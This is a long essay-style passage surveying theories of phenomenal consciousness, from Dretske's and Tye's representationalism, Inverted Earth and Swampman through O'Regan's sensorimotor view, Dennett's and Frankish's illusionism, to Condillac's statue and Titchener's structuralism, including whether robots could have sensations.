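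Functions also make mistakes possible. If a fuel gauge's needle sticks at "full" while the tank runs dry, it no longer indicates how much petrol there is. But because its function is still to indicate this, it represents the empty tank as full. Smoke indicates fire, but that is not its function, so smoke without a fire is not a mistake. Dretske can treat a hallucinated tomato as the same kind of mistake as the gauge's false reading.

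Dretske thinks that nothing intrinsic to the brain makes the difference between a red quality and a green one. A fuel gauge works similarly. It can represent a full tank without containing any petrol, and examining the needle alone won't show whether it represents a full tank or an empty one, because another manufacturer might have put "full" at the other end of the dial. Levine found nothing in the physical story of seeing an apple that suited it to the red experience. Dretske would expect this, because he takes redness to be a property that the experience represents the apple as having, not a property of the brain.

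Dretske calls a gauge's representations conventional because an engineer gave the gauge its function, and he calls those of the senses natural because their functions evolved. He also distinguishes the functions that a sense inherits, which he calls systemic, from those that an animal acquires. A cook can learn that a certain smell means burning milk, but her sense of smell already had its inherited function. Dretske takes experiences to be sensory representations of the systemic kind.

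It isn't always obvious what a sensation represents. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster, so feelings of warmth and cold don't seem to represent temperature as a thermometer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Gray that such sensations don't represent heat, temperature, conductivity or energy. A representationalist could reply that the skin's function is to register something we have no ordinary word for, perhaps how fast the body is gaining or losing heat. But if no physical property fits, feeling warm would be a kind of permanent illusion.

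### What Tye adds

On Dretske's definition alone, a plant might represent the temperature, since evolution could have given the movement of water in its stem the function of indicating warmth. Tye's version of representationalism, the PANIC theory, has a condition that rules plants out. It identifies what an experience is like with poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content.

Content is intentional when it is about something, whether or not that thing exists. A person who has lost a leg can still feel pain in it, and Tye would say that the pain represents something as wrong in the missing leg. Content is abstract when no particular object is part of it, so seeing a real tomato and hallucinating one can have the same content. To explain "nonconceptual", Tye imagines two people looking at a telescope from the same angle, only one of whom recognises it. It looks much the same to both,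 because their experiences represent its surfaces, edges and colours in much the same way, and that doesn't require the concept of a telescope.

Content is poised when it can directly affect what a creature believes and wants. A person who feels the heat of a stove can come to believe that the stove is on, or want to move away from it. A thermometer has no beliefs or desires for its reading to affect, and a thermostat's reading affects only the boiler.

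Tye uses the Venus flytrap to show that plants do not learn from what happens to them. If flies began carrying a substance on their wings that made flytraps sick for days, each plant would keep snapping at flies for as long as it had the strength, because its behaviour is inherited. An animal that avoids food that once made it ill has learned, and Tye thinks that sensations are widespread among animals. How widespread they are depends on which animals have something like beliefs and desires, and people will disagree about that too.

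A robot made of any material could satisfy Tye's condition if its heat sensors fed states that worked as beliefs and desires do. Dretske's condition is harder for the same robot to meet. Its heat sensor has the function of indicating heat only because an engineer gave it that function, as with the fuel gauge, so its representations seem to be conventional. This obstacle would come from the robot's history rather than its material, so a machine whose sensors had developed through something like natural selection might have sensations, even if an identical machine built in a workshop had none.

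### Inverted Earth

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, describes a planet that is just like Earth except that everything has the complementary colour. The sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English, but their word "blue" means yellow, so they call their sky "blue". (The idea of the planet came from Harman, as Block acknowledges according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*.) The argument then runs:

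1. Scientists knock out a woman on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change the colour of her skin and leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her counterpart.
2. The lenses cancel out the inverted colours, so when she wakes the sky looks the way it always has, and she notices nothing.
3. After enough time there, the state she is in when she looks at the sky comes to represent yellow, because yellow things are what now normally cause it.
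4. The sky still looks to her the way it did on the first morning.
5. So what her experience represents has changed, while what it is like has not, and the two are not the same.

Block thought this story made a better argument than the inverted spectrum, which compares two people who cannot check each other's experience. This story involves only one person, and she seems well placed to know whether the sky has changed.

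Dretske's theory gives a simple way to resist the third step. Human colour vision evolved on Earth, where the relevant state acquired the function of indicating blue. Fifty years among yellow skies don't change that history. The woman's experience still represents the sky as blue, and so misrepresents it, even though her word "blue" may have come to mean yellow.

This reply ties what people feel to their evolutionary past, and Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1986) makes that look like a mistake. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp, and the resulting chemical reaction happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. Swampman burns a finger at a campfire and complains. But he has no ancestors, so his nerve endings and brain states have no evolved functions. If experiences need inherited functions, he represents nothing and feels nothing.

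Many philosophers find it very hard to believe that Swampman has no feelings. The claim doesn't contradict physicalism, because Swampman and the person he resembles have different pasts, and the past is part of the physical world. But if it is true, a doctor who examined his burnt finger could find nothing missing, and would still be wrong to give him a painkiller, because he would have no pain. Someone who accepts this has no special reason to object when the same theory implies that a well-made robot has no feelings either.

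A representationalist can instead leave evolution out and say that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Swampman can then feel the fire, but the woman's experiences of the sky do come to represent yellow. The representationalist therefore has to deny the fourth step of Block's argument and say that the look of the sky changes as well. Block objects that the woman can remember how the sky looked on each of her past birthdays, and that it always looked the same. William Lycan and Tye have answered that what her memories represent changes too. When she says that the sky is as blue as it was thirty years ago, "blue" now means yellow for her, and she falsely remembers having seen a yellow sky on Earth.

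This explains why she wouldn't notice the change, but the change is still hard to imagine. If the sky gradually went from looking blue to looking yellow, one might expect it to look green to her for some years in between. The defender can say that her beliefs also come to be about yellow without ever being about green. But a belief might be partly about blue and partly about yellow for a while, and it is hard to imagine how a colour could look divided in that way. *On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth* (Bartlett, 2008) concludes that the case is a more serious problem for theories based on regular causes than even their critics have supposed.

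Some representationalists avoid the problem in both stories by holding that one kind of content depends only on what is inside the head. The woman's brain is the same in the relevant respects after she moves, and Swampman's is the same as the original person's, so this kind of content stays the same in both cases. Chalmers defends such a view, but he also thinks that experiences represent in a phenomenal way that no causal role can account for. His version may be true, but it can't explain feelings in terms of information, because it assumes feelings from the start.

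Physicalists can also accept Block's conclusion. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Papineau argues that conscious sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to anything else. He goes further than Block, who thinks that experiences have such features in addition to representing things. On Papineau's view, the woman's experience of the sky stays the same because she herself stays the same, whatever the experience represents.

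### Moods and the awfulness of pain

Someone can wake up depressed, elated or anxious for no reason, and the mood doesn't seem to be about anything. Yet each mood has its own feel, which is a problem for the view that how a state feels depends on what it represents.

Tye and Lycan reply that moods have objects, though vague ones. An elated person's surroundings seem beautiful and exciting, and an anxious person feels that something bad is about to happen. This is plausible as a partial account of moods. But a person can calmly judge that something bad is about to happen without being anxious, and it isn't clear that the rest of anxiety consists of representing anything.

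Pain at first seems easier to explain as information about the body, because people describe pains as burning or stabbing and feel them in a particular place, as if something were wrong there. Lycan points out, however, that a headache is also awful, and that its awfulness can be separated from its throbbing. Different systems in the nervous system are responsible for the two, and morphine can remove the distress and the urge to make the pain stop while leaving the throbbing. He treats the throbbing as something the pain represents and the awfulness as the pain's effect on what people do and want.

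This is a sensible account of pain, but it makes representation only part of how a pain feels. Functionalism has to explain the rest, including the part people most want a doctor to relieve.

### Pressing a sponge

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë think it is a mistake to look for the quality of a sensation in a state of any kind. In *Sensory consciousness explained* (2005), they and Erik Myin describe sensory feel as a skill that people exercise rather than something that happens to them, an idea they call counterintuitive. O'Regan and Noë first set out this sensorimotor view in 2001.

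O'Regan's main example in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* is softness. When someone presses a sponge, it gives way. In his view, the softness they feel consists of the law linking their pressing to the changes at their fingertips. The brain controls the hand and registers those changes, but he holds that no part of it generates softness, because softness isn't the kind of thing that anything could generate.

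He explains the differences between the senses in the same way. Walking towards a bell strengthens the signal from the ears. Shutting one's eyes cuts off the signal from a lamp but not from a bell. Seeing and hearing obey different laws of this kind, which is why red does not look the way a bell sounds. The view also predicts that a person could come to see through the skin if signals there obeyed the laws of vision, which experiments in sensory substitution are meant to show.

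Colour is a harder case, because people don't press on it. Arrabales and O'Regan (2010), in *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, identify redness with the way a red thing changes the light. If someone tilts a sheet of red paper, or carries it from sunlight to lamplight, the light reaching the eye changes in a different pattern than it would with green paper. In *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels*, O'Regan (2012) cites a study he wrote with Philipona that set out to predict, from the way surfaces reflect light, how people name colours and which hues look pure to them. He admits that colours and smells don't seem to involve acting on the world, and calls it a wager that the approach will cover them.

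O'Regan argues that to experience red while staring at a red wall without moving, someone need only be aware that certain movements would bring certain changes. He compares this to feeling at home in the living room. A person sitting still on the sofa has that feeling because they know, without thinking about it, that one door leads to the kitchen and another to the bedroom. Even a paralysed person can expect the changes that movement used to bring.

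It remains to explain why touching a sponge feels more real than thinking about one. O'Regan names three features of sensing that thought lacks:

- **Bodiliness.** Moving the body immediately changes what the senses register.
- **Insubordinateness.** What the senses register can also change when the person does nothing, as when an insect brushes against a finger.
- **Grabbiness.** A sudden change seizes the person's attention. Somebody whose finger meets a pin in the sponge can't choose to ignore it.

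Together, he thinks, these make up the sense that something is present and imposing itself on us.

### A robot that washes dishes

Thermostats, missile guidance systems and plants also interact with their surroundings according to laws, and O'Regan is sure that none of them feels anything. A person can scrub a plate while talking to a friend without noticing how soft the sponge is. He concludes that sensorimotor laws determine only the quality of a sensation. To feel it consciously, the person must also have what he calls cognitive access to it.

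He explains what this takes by imagining a robot that washes dishes. It detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, so it wipes the plates with the sponge. Nobody would conclude from this that it was conscious of the softness. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness wouldn't show that it was conscious either, because the dishwashing program could produce the message automatically.

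The robot would have to know what it was doing in a much wider sense. While attending to the sponge, it would need to be able to turn its attention to the heat of the water, the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It might notice that there were more dishes than usual, or think that reading a book would be more pleasant. It would also need a notion of itself as the one doing all this. O'Regan thinks that engineers will find these abilities very difficult but not impossible to build, and that a robot which had them and exercised the skills of touch would feel the sponge.

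Newborn babies and many animals have little of this wider knowledge, so O'Regan concludes that they are less conscious and may not feel pain as adults do. He calls this conclusion uncomfortable and says that we need other reasons to give babies anaesthetics. Tye's condition is less demanding, because an animal can want to get away from a fire without reflecting on what else it might be doing.

Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian credentials*, objects that O'Regan leaves out emotion, which a robot may need for the right sense of self. O'Regan had considered the idea that drives and emotions produce feeling, and rejected it because it doesn't explain why those mechanisms feel like anything. But one can also fairly ask why cognitive access feels like anything.

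### What remains of the gap

Representationalists such as Dretske and Tye can answer part of Levine's question about the apple and the cucumber. They can say that one brain process is an experience of red and the other an experience of green because of the colours they represent. This answer matches each quality to a brain state without requiring anything in the brain to resemble a colour.

Mary, however, could have learned all this in her black and white room: which surfaces each state of the visual system represents, what it evolved to do, and how it affects belief and desire. It still seems that she would learn something from seeing the rose. Many representationalists reply that she gains only a phenomenal concept, but Chalmers's dilemma is as much a problem for them as for identity theorists. Tye gave this reply but later came to think that the idea of a phenomenal concept was confused.

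The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the representational theory might not answer Levine's question about what it is like to have an experience. Someone with a green after-image can easily name its colour. If a friend asks what it is like to experience that green, they can only point to a coat of the same colour and can't describe it further. The theory mainly explains the green itself, and knowing that the green belongs to the blob they seem to see and not to the brain doesn't explain what it is like to experience it.

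O'Regan says he wants to dissolve the problem rather than solve it. He thinks that once we are clear that feeling softness *means* interacting with something that gives way, we can't conceive of a soft sponge that feels hard. For softness this is fairly convincing. But giving way is a fact about the sponge and the hand, and we can still ask whether pressing the sponge feels the same to two people, or feels like anything to a robot. O'Regan agrees that a robot could use the law of softness and feel nothing, so whether there is any feeling at all must depend on cognitive access.

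O'Regan acknowledges that knowing a sponge is soft isn't the same as feeling its softness, since one can learn the fact from a book. He answers that someone feeling the sponge also has access to many other facts, such as that the contact is through the fingers of the right hand, that moving them changes it, and that a pinprick could interrupt it at any moment. He claims that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than potential access to all of these facts. Block has suggested that this doesn't narrow the explanatory gap, and that it assumes consciousness while calling it access. Anyone who can conceive of a zombie can conceive of one with access to every fact on O'Regan's list.

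O'Regan suspects that people resist his view because they are afraid of being classed with machines. Some may be, but that doesn't show that they are wrong. His better argument is a comparison with biology. People once thought that living things must contain a vital spirit, and biologists stopped looking for one as they learned to explain how organisms interact with their surroundings. He expects the mystery of feeling to disappear in the same way. But biologists had to explain growth, healing and reproduction, which are things that organisms do, and the mechanisms explained them as fully as moving molecules explain heat. The comparison will persuade only people who already think that feeling warm is also something we do.

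## The view that there are no private qualities to supply

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) wants people to feel as uneasy talking about qualia as they would appealing to an élan vital in biology. A biologist who used that phrase today would have to explain what it meant before anyone took it seriously. If Dennett is right, it is pointless to ask whether a sensor could supply the private quality of warmth, because human beings have no such quality either.

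### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined that everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking into their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. None of this would affect how people talk to each other about beetles, so the word doesn't name the thing in the box in their shared language.

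Wittgenstein was thinking of words like "pain". Children learn the word when they graze their knees, and adults use it to ask for help and describe symptoms to doctors. If the word named an object that only its owner could inspect, that object could differ from person to person, or be missing, and every conversation about pain would go on as before. Wittgenstein did not conclude that nobody is ever in pain, but wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either", which Dennett regards as hedging.

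Someone might reply that she can at least name the beetle for her own use. Wittgenstein's answer is his argument against a private language, one whose words only the speaker could understand. He imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which has no outward signs. The core of the argument is this:

1. If "S" means anything, using it correctly must differ from merely seeming to.
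2. When the man writes "S" today, he relies on his impression that he has had this sensation before.
3. He can check that impression only against his memory of the first sensation, which is one more impression. Wittgenstein compares this to buying a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first was true.
4. So being right about "S" does not differ from seeming right, and "S" means nothing.

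Wittgenstein then supposes that whenever the man writes "S", a gauge shows that his blood pressure has risen. Now "S" has a use, since he can report the rise without the gauge. But it no longer matters whether he recognised the same inner quality each time, so long as the reports are right.

Critics usually attack the fourth step. A walker who counts the birds on a lake and never goes back can't check the count, but it was still right or wrong. Wittgenstein's defenders answer that other people could have counted the birds, whereas nobody else could ever have checked "S". This is a fair answer, but it limits the argument to qualities that only one person could check. If warmth is a brain state, or if, as Block believes, scientists can investigate qualia, the argument doesn't apply.

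### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett says that philosophers have traditionally taken qualia to be ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehended by the person who has them. He thinks that nothing in experience has all these properties, and that the everyday idea behind qualia is too confused to repair.

He illustrates that idea with a machine that tastes wine. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, chemical sensors analyse it, and the machine types out a verdict such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". It might be more accurate and consistent than any human taster. Anyone who is sure that the machine would never enjoy what people enjoy in a wine, however well it worked, believes in qualia in the sense Dennett is attacking.

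His main example concerns two coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says that it tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some later stage of tasting, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he loved.

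Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice while his standards stayed the same, which would put him in the position Sanborn claims to be in. Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, just as people who visit their old school are surprised by how small the desks are. Or both taste and standards may have shifted a little for each man.

Chase can't settle this by taking another sip. To say that the coffee tastes the same, he has to compare it with a memory, and the memory may have changed. His judgment depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, and he can't tell from it how much each contributed.

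Other people can help up to a point. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after first trying it, nobody should trust his memory of how one tasted six years ago. If physiologists find damage close to Sanborn's taste buds, his story becomes more likely. These tests might identify an extreme case, but Dennett argues that they can't distinguish a small change in taste from a small change in standards.

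He makes the difficulty worse by supposing that surgeons have rewired Chase's tongue so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time Chase adapts and behaves exactly as he did before the operation. Physiologists trace the adaptation to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. This leaves two possibilities:

- The tastes are still scrambled, but Chase's memories have changed to match, so he notices nothing.
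- The comparison with memory happens before the taste arises, and it now gives him the old taste of sugar again.

The physiological findings are the same in both cases, and the two cases would seem the same to Chase. The physiologists also cannot ask him to choose between them, because they were called in to check his opinion.

Dennett concludes that Chase doesn't apprehend his qualia directly, and that his opinion about whether a taste has stayed constant is no better than his opinion about whether the room has stayed at the same temperature. Chase could avoid this conclusion by agreeing with his wife, who tells him that disliking the coffee is enough to change its taste. Experienced beer drinkers similarly insist that nobody ever comes to like the taste of the first sip. But then the taste depends partly on the drinker's reactions, so it isn't intrinsic.

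This is a serious problem for anyone who ascribes all four properties to qualia. Block can accept most of it, since he already allows that people make mistakes about their own qualia. One might also object that Chase knows how the coffee tastes *now*, whatever he has forgotten. Dennett asks what use this knowledge is if Chase can't work out from it whether he is in Sanborn's position, but it may be of little use for that and still be knowledge. And even if no evidence could decide between the two accounts of the rewired tongue, Dennett needs a further reason to say that neither is true, much as Wittgenstein does with the diary.

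### The torn box and the guitar string

Dennett also has to explain why experience seems ineffable. He uses the example of an old spy trick in which two agents who have never met each carry half of a torn Jell-O box. No practical description would capture the shape of the torn edge, but each half identifies the other perfectly. The only practical way to specify the shape is to hold up one half and say "whatever fits this". Dennett thinks people do something similar when they attend to the cry of an osprey and cannot describe it. Their hearing responds to a complicated property of the sound, and they can identify that property only as the one they are responding to.

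On this account, experience is ineffable only in practice, and training can change what people can describe. For example, the open low E string of a guitar seems to make a single sound. If the player touches the string lightly at its midpoint and plucks again, a higher note rings out alone. When the player then plucks the open string again, most people can hear that higher note within the sound.

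The example shows that an apparently simple quality can have parts. It is less convincing about the parts, since the higher note is no easier to describe than the original sound. Dennett accepts privacy only in the sense that people's senses differ, which ordinary tests can discover, and half a Jell-O box is private in the same sense.

### RoboMary

Dennett thinks the story of Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, depends on a similar failure of imagination. In his version, her captors try to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She notices the trick at once, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. Most people find this incredible, but Dennett replies that they are imagining someone who knows a great deal about colour vision rather than everything about it.

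He added RoboMary in *Sweet Dreams* (2005). She is a robot of a type that normally has colour cameras, but hers are black and white. She knows everything about how robots of her type process colour, so she writes a program that looks up the usual colour of each object and adds the right codes to the signals from her cameras. When her colour cameras arrive, she learns nothing new.

Critics could object that RoboMary cheated by giving herself colour vision, so in Dennett's second version engineers have locked her colour system to register only shades of grey. She builds a working model of a normal robot of her type, shows it a ripe tomato and records everything that follows, including what the model remembers, expects and prefers. She then adjusts her other states to match the model's final state. This leaves her as she would have been if she had seen the tomato in colour, even though she never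 received the colour signal.

A functionalist can say that RoboMary then knows what it is like to see red, while a believer in qualia will say that she has copied the effects of the experience but not the experience itself. Even if she does know, she may not have deduced it. A neuroscientist who designed a pill that made people see red could learn what red looks like by taking it, but wouldn't have deduced this from the design. RoboMary likewise has to change herself as well as reason, though Dennett can answer that for a robot, making such changes is what imagining is. The story weakens the assumption that Mary must be surprised, but it doesn't prove that she wouldn't be.

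### Weak and strong illusionism

Frankish (2016) named the view "illusionism" in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* and introduced it with the example of people who claim to move objects with their minds. Scientists could accept the claim and add psychic forces to physics, accept it and look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish thinks dualists take the first approach to consciousness, identity theorists and representationalists take the second, and illusionists take the third.

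Weak illusionists believe that experiences have phenomenal properties, but that people wrongly think these are ineffable, intrinsic, private or infallibly known. Many physicalists hold some version of this view. Strong illusionists, including Frankish, deny that there are any phenomenal properties. On the strong view, a person by the fire is in a physical state that introspection misrepresents as having a felt quality of warmth. Frankish calls the properties of such states quasi-phenomenal.

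Frankish argues that the weak view is unstable. Its defenders deny that experience has ineffable, private and similar qualities, but still say that something "feely" remains, and they must explain what it is. If it is only whatever makes people judge that they have feelings, their view is strong illusionism, but if it is more than that, they still face Levine's explanatory gap. Frankish admits that a physicalist who is willing to accept the gap can keep the weak view.

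A comparison by Nicholas Humphrey illustrates the strong view. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that, from exactly one angle, looks like an impossible solid triangle. Similarly, a brain state might look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but magical to the person introspecting it.

In his textbook *Consciousness* (2005), Frankish described Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used two cameras to follow moving objects and guide its hands. Nobody thought that its vision had any felt quality. A strong illusionist would say that human vision has no such quality either. Unlike Cog, people have a complicated awareness of their own sensory states, together with all the reactions those states provoke. Frankish thinks an inner life consists of this awareness and these reactions. He therefore rejects the description of zombies as "dark inside", since they would have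 the same self-awareness as people and so the same inner life.

One of his arguments for illusionism, which people also commonly make about UFOs, is that if we can fully explain why people believe in something without supposing that it exists, their belief is no evidence for it. Many dualists accept that physical causes fully explain what people say about their experiences, so they should worry about this argument. It threatens identity theorists much less, because they can say that experiences are among those physical causes.

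### Explaining the judgement that there is a gap

A strong illusionist has to explain why people are so sure that the firing of C-fibres has a feel that no account of the firing captures, but not why the firing feels like pain. Frankish calls the first task the illusion problem. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, calls a closely related task the meta-problem of consciousness, and everyone who thinks about consciousness has some reason to work on it.

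Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish explains that a robot with such a model would describe its grasp of an apple as a private essence with no physical properties, because the model would leave out the mechanisms of attention. Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature of something real rather than an illusion.

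A more recent proposal, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), starts from an idea of Andy Clark and his colleagues. They think the brain treats intermediate conclusions such as "red" as almost certain because hesitating over a predator's red beak would be dangerous. People can question everything else about a scene, even whether they are dreaming, but not the redness, so they come to think of it as a peculiar thing in its own right.

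Fernando and colleagues think this leaves out why anyone would talk about it. They attribute such talk to a powerful human urge to make oneself understood, which other apes don't share and words can never satisfy. The eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, while an adult reads about four words per second, or roughly 190 bits. (The paper calls the difference two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about fifty thousand.) People therefore demand an explanation of experience that would let someone else relive it, and when every explanation falls short, they conclude that there is a gap.

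This is a plausible account of why nobody can fully describe a sunset. It works less well for a plain red wall, where there is little to report beyond a single shade, yet people still feel that the description leaves out how the wall looks. The proposal also doesn't lead to illusionism, because on this account judging something to be pink is only part of experiencing pink.

### Seeming to be in pain

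The usual reply to illusionists is that seeming to have an experience is already having one. A desert traveller can seem to see water where there is only sand, but someone who seems to themselves to be in agony is in agony. John Searle raised roughly this objection, and Kripke made the same point when he said that whatever feels like pain is pain. In a 2018 essay, Galen Strawson called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made, because any illusion of experience would itself be an experience.

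Frankish replies that "seeming" has two meanings here. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, the objection is correct but irrelevant, since illusionists don't believe in such experiences. Illusionists use "seeming" to mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful quality, and that representation can be false. The objector will say that this is nothing like being in pain. Frankish agrees that this is the point in dispute, but says the objection adds no reason to reject his view.

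François Kammerer tries to explain why the objection seems unanswerable. According to Frankish, he suggests that people are born with a theory of illusion, on which a false experience of something affects the mind just as a true one would, except that the thing is absent. This works well for water in the desert. Now apply it to pain:

1. A false experience of pain would affect the mind just as a true one does.
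2. Anyone affected in that way is in pain.
3. So in a false experience of pain, the pain would be both absent and present.

Kammerer concludes that illusionists can't state their view with the everyday idea of an illusion. They need a technical one, such as a false representation that the mind produces regularly and that persists even when the person knows better. His proposal would explain why illusionism would sound absurd even if it were true, but the absurdity isn't evidence that it is true.

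Chalmers objects that phenomenal consciousness is something a theory has to explain, not a theory people invented to explain their behaviour, and that people know about it through direct acquaintance. Frankish answers that a person must represent an experience to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong. Even if acquaintance is infallible, what the person believes or says about the experience could still be mistaken.

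Chalmers has also given a simpler version of the objection. People sometimes feel pain, but if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, so strong illusionism is false. Frankish can accept that people feel pain in the sense that they are in the state they dread and complain about, and deny only that this state has a phenomenal property. But most people are more certain that a burn hurts than of any principle about mental representation, and they will doubt that Frankish's sense of "feel pain" covers everything they are certain of.

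It is unclear how much theory that certainty involves. In *New essay in draft* (2016), Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as the feature that sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams have and the release of growth hormone lacks. He leaves privacy and non-physical properties out of the definition, and thinks everyone should accept that phenomenal consciousness in this sense exists. An illusionist could agree and add that it is quasi-phenomenal. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) doubts that people in general are under any illusion, since "qualia" and "phenomenal property" are technical terms that philosophers define in terms of each other.

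Tartaglia objects in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that people built science's physical picture of the world on experience, so they can hardly use that picture to dismiss experience. Frankish replies that people can learn about the world accurately through experience and still be wrong about what experience itself is like. Someone can see correctly that a postbox is red, in the sense that it reflects light in a certain way, and still be mistaken in thinking that the experience has a reddish feel.

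### Keeping the word

Dennett concludes that there are no qualia because nothing has all four of his properties. In *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) reject that inference. People in the ancient world had false beliefs about gold but were still talking about gold, and qualia could likewise exist and be unlike anything philosophers have said about them. Chrisley and Sloman add that Frankish's illusionism should be called hallucinationism, because an illusion is a mistaken perception of something that is there, whereas in a hallucination there is nothing there to see.

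Chrisley and Sloman propose that the word "qualia" refers to properties of certain states of the brain's virtual machine. A virtual machine is what a running program creates. A web browser has open windows and a page history, which are real but can't be found by looking at the chips. Suppose that a robot monitors its own virtual machine states and sorts them into types, using concepts it has developed itself. Those concepts get their meaning from the robot's history and apply only to states that its monitors classify. It therefore makes no sense for the robot to ask whether another robot has a state of one of these types, even if the two are exact duplicates. Chrisley and Sloman compare this to asking whether two places are the same when each belongs to a different moving frame of reference.

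The robot would naturally conclude that its states were private and ineffable. This would be true of its concepts but not of the states themselves, which an engineer could in principle inspect. The engineer could also check whether the robot had misclassified a state, a check that Wittgenstein's diarist lacked.

Believers in private qualities will object that this changes the subject. Chrisley and Sloman reply that they are still talking about whatever causes people to talk about qualia. They accept that this isn't enough to show that qualia exist, because something also caused people to talk about witches, who didn't exist. For qualia to exist, the causes must have enough in common to count as one kind of thing, and only research can show whether they do. If they don't, engineers might still build robots with virtual machines of the right kind. The robots would then have qualia and people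 would not, though some of the robots might claim the opposite.

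## The view that consciousness consists of sensations

Illusionists think that introspection misleads people about their sensations. Other philosophers and psychologists have trusted introspection, and some believed that people who look inward find only sensations. In their view, sensations become memories, desires and thoughts when they return or combine.

### Condillac's statue

John Locke traced our ideas to two sources, sensation and the mind's reflection on its own activity. The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac thought sensation was enough. In his *Treatise on the Sensations* (1754), he imagines a statue, organised inside like a human being, and gives it one sense at a time. With only the sense of smell, it can know nothing but odours, and has no idea of colour, shape, size or anything outside itself. When someone holds a rose in front of it, the statue is, as far as it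 can tell, the smell of a rose.

Condillac then tries to derive the rest of the mind:

- **Attention.** The first smell takes up the statue's whole capacity to feel. Attention is just this, or as New Advent, a Catholic reference site, puts it, "an exclusive sensation".
- **Memory.** When the rose is gone, its smell lingers more faintly.
- **Comparison and judgement.** If a carnation arrives while the smell of the rose still lingers, the statue attends to both. Attending to two smells at once is comparing them, and comparing them leads to a judgement about how they differ.
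- **Desire.** Some smells are pleasanter than others. A statue that remembers a better smell while it has a worse one wants the better one back.

Condillac called all these faculties transformed sensations. Touch comes last, because it teaches the statue that other things exist. The statue feels contact in both places when its hand presses its own chest, but only in the hand when it presses a table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, he wanted to prove that a rich enough array of sensations would give the statue all human knowledge and abilities.

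The weakest step in Condillac's argument is from having two smells to comparing them. Someone can hear two notes together without noticing which is higher, and the statue could likewise have both smells without noticing that they differ. Condillac can reply that the statue is organised to notice the difference. Some scholars think he allowed the mind more natural activity, including instincts, than his reputation suggests. But if he makes that reply, the statue's mind consists of both its sensations and what it can do with them.

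Showing that thoughts come from sensations also wouldn't show that they consist of sensations. A child may learn to add by handling pebbles, but it doesn't follow that a thought about seven and five consists of feelings of pebbles.

### Forty-four thousand elements

In the 1890s Edward Titchener, an English psychologist at Cornell University, turned the idea into a laboratory programme that became known as structuralism. He wanted to find the simplest elements of consciousness and the laws by which they combine. His observers trained themselves to describe sensations rather than things. An observer looking at a book was supposed to report its colours and their brightness, and reporting a book counted as a mistake.

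Titchener listed the elements of consciousness in *An Outline of Psychology* (1896). Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, give his total as around 44,000. Vision accounted for 32,820, hearing for 11,600 and taste for four, and the skin, muscles and internal organs supplied a few more. The elements were of two kinds, sensations and feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and varied in five ways, including quality and intensity.

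A count like this depends on a rule for when two sensations are the same. The obvious rule, that they are the same if the observer can't tell them apart, leads to a contradiction. In a series of colour samples, each can look the same as the next although the first looks different from the last. By the rule, each sensation is the same as the next, so the first and last should be the same too. An experimenter can still estimate how many steps people can distinguish, but that number describes their ability to tell colours apart and may not be a count of things in their minds.

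The programme faltered when trained observers in different laboratories disagreed, most famously about whether some thoughts have no sensory quality, and nobody had an agreed way to tell who was right. Behaviourists concluded that psychologists should study what people do instead, and structuralism did not outlast Titchener, who died in 1927. Its collapse counts heavily against his method, but consciousness might consist of sensations even if introspection cannot produce a reliable list of them.

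William James had already objected to the elements themselves. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he wrote that "No one ever had a simple sensation by itself." He thought that people are conscious of many objects and relations at once from birth, and that they pick out simple sensations by attending very selectively. In *The Stream of Consciousness* (1892), he compared psychologists who begin with simple sensations to people building a house out of bricks. Bricks exist before the house, but a diner who picks out the taste of thyme in a stew has no reason to think that this taste existed separately before the taste of the stew.

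James also argued that no one can show that the same sensation ever occurs twice. Grass outside the window looks the same green in sun and in shade, yet a painter would have to use bright yellow for one part and dark brown for another. People see the same grass again and assume that the sensation is the same because they care about the grass. A note sounds different in a rising scale than in a falling one, and silence is delicious after noise.

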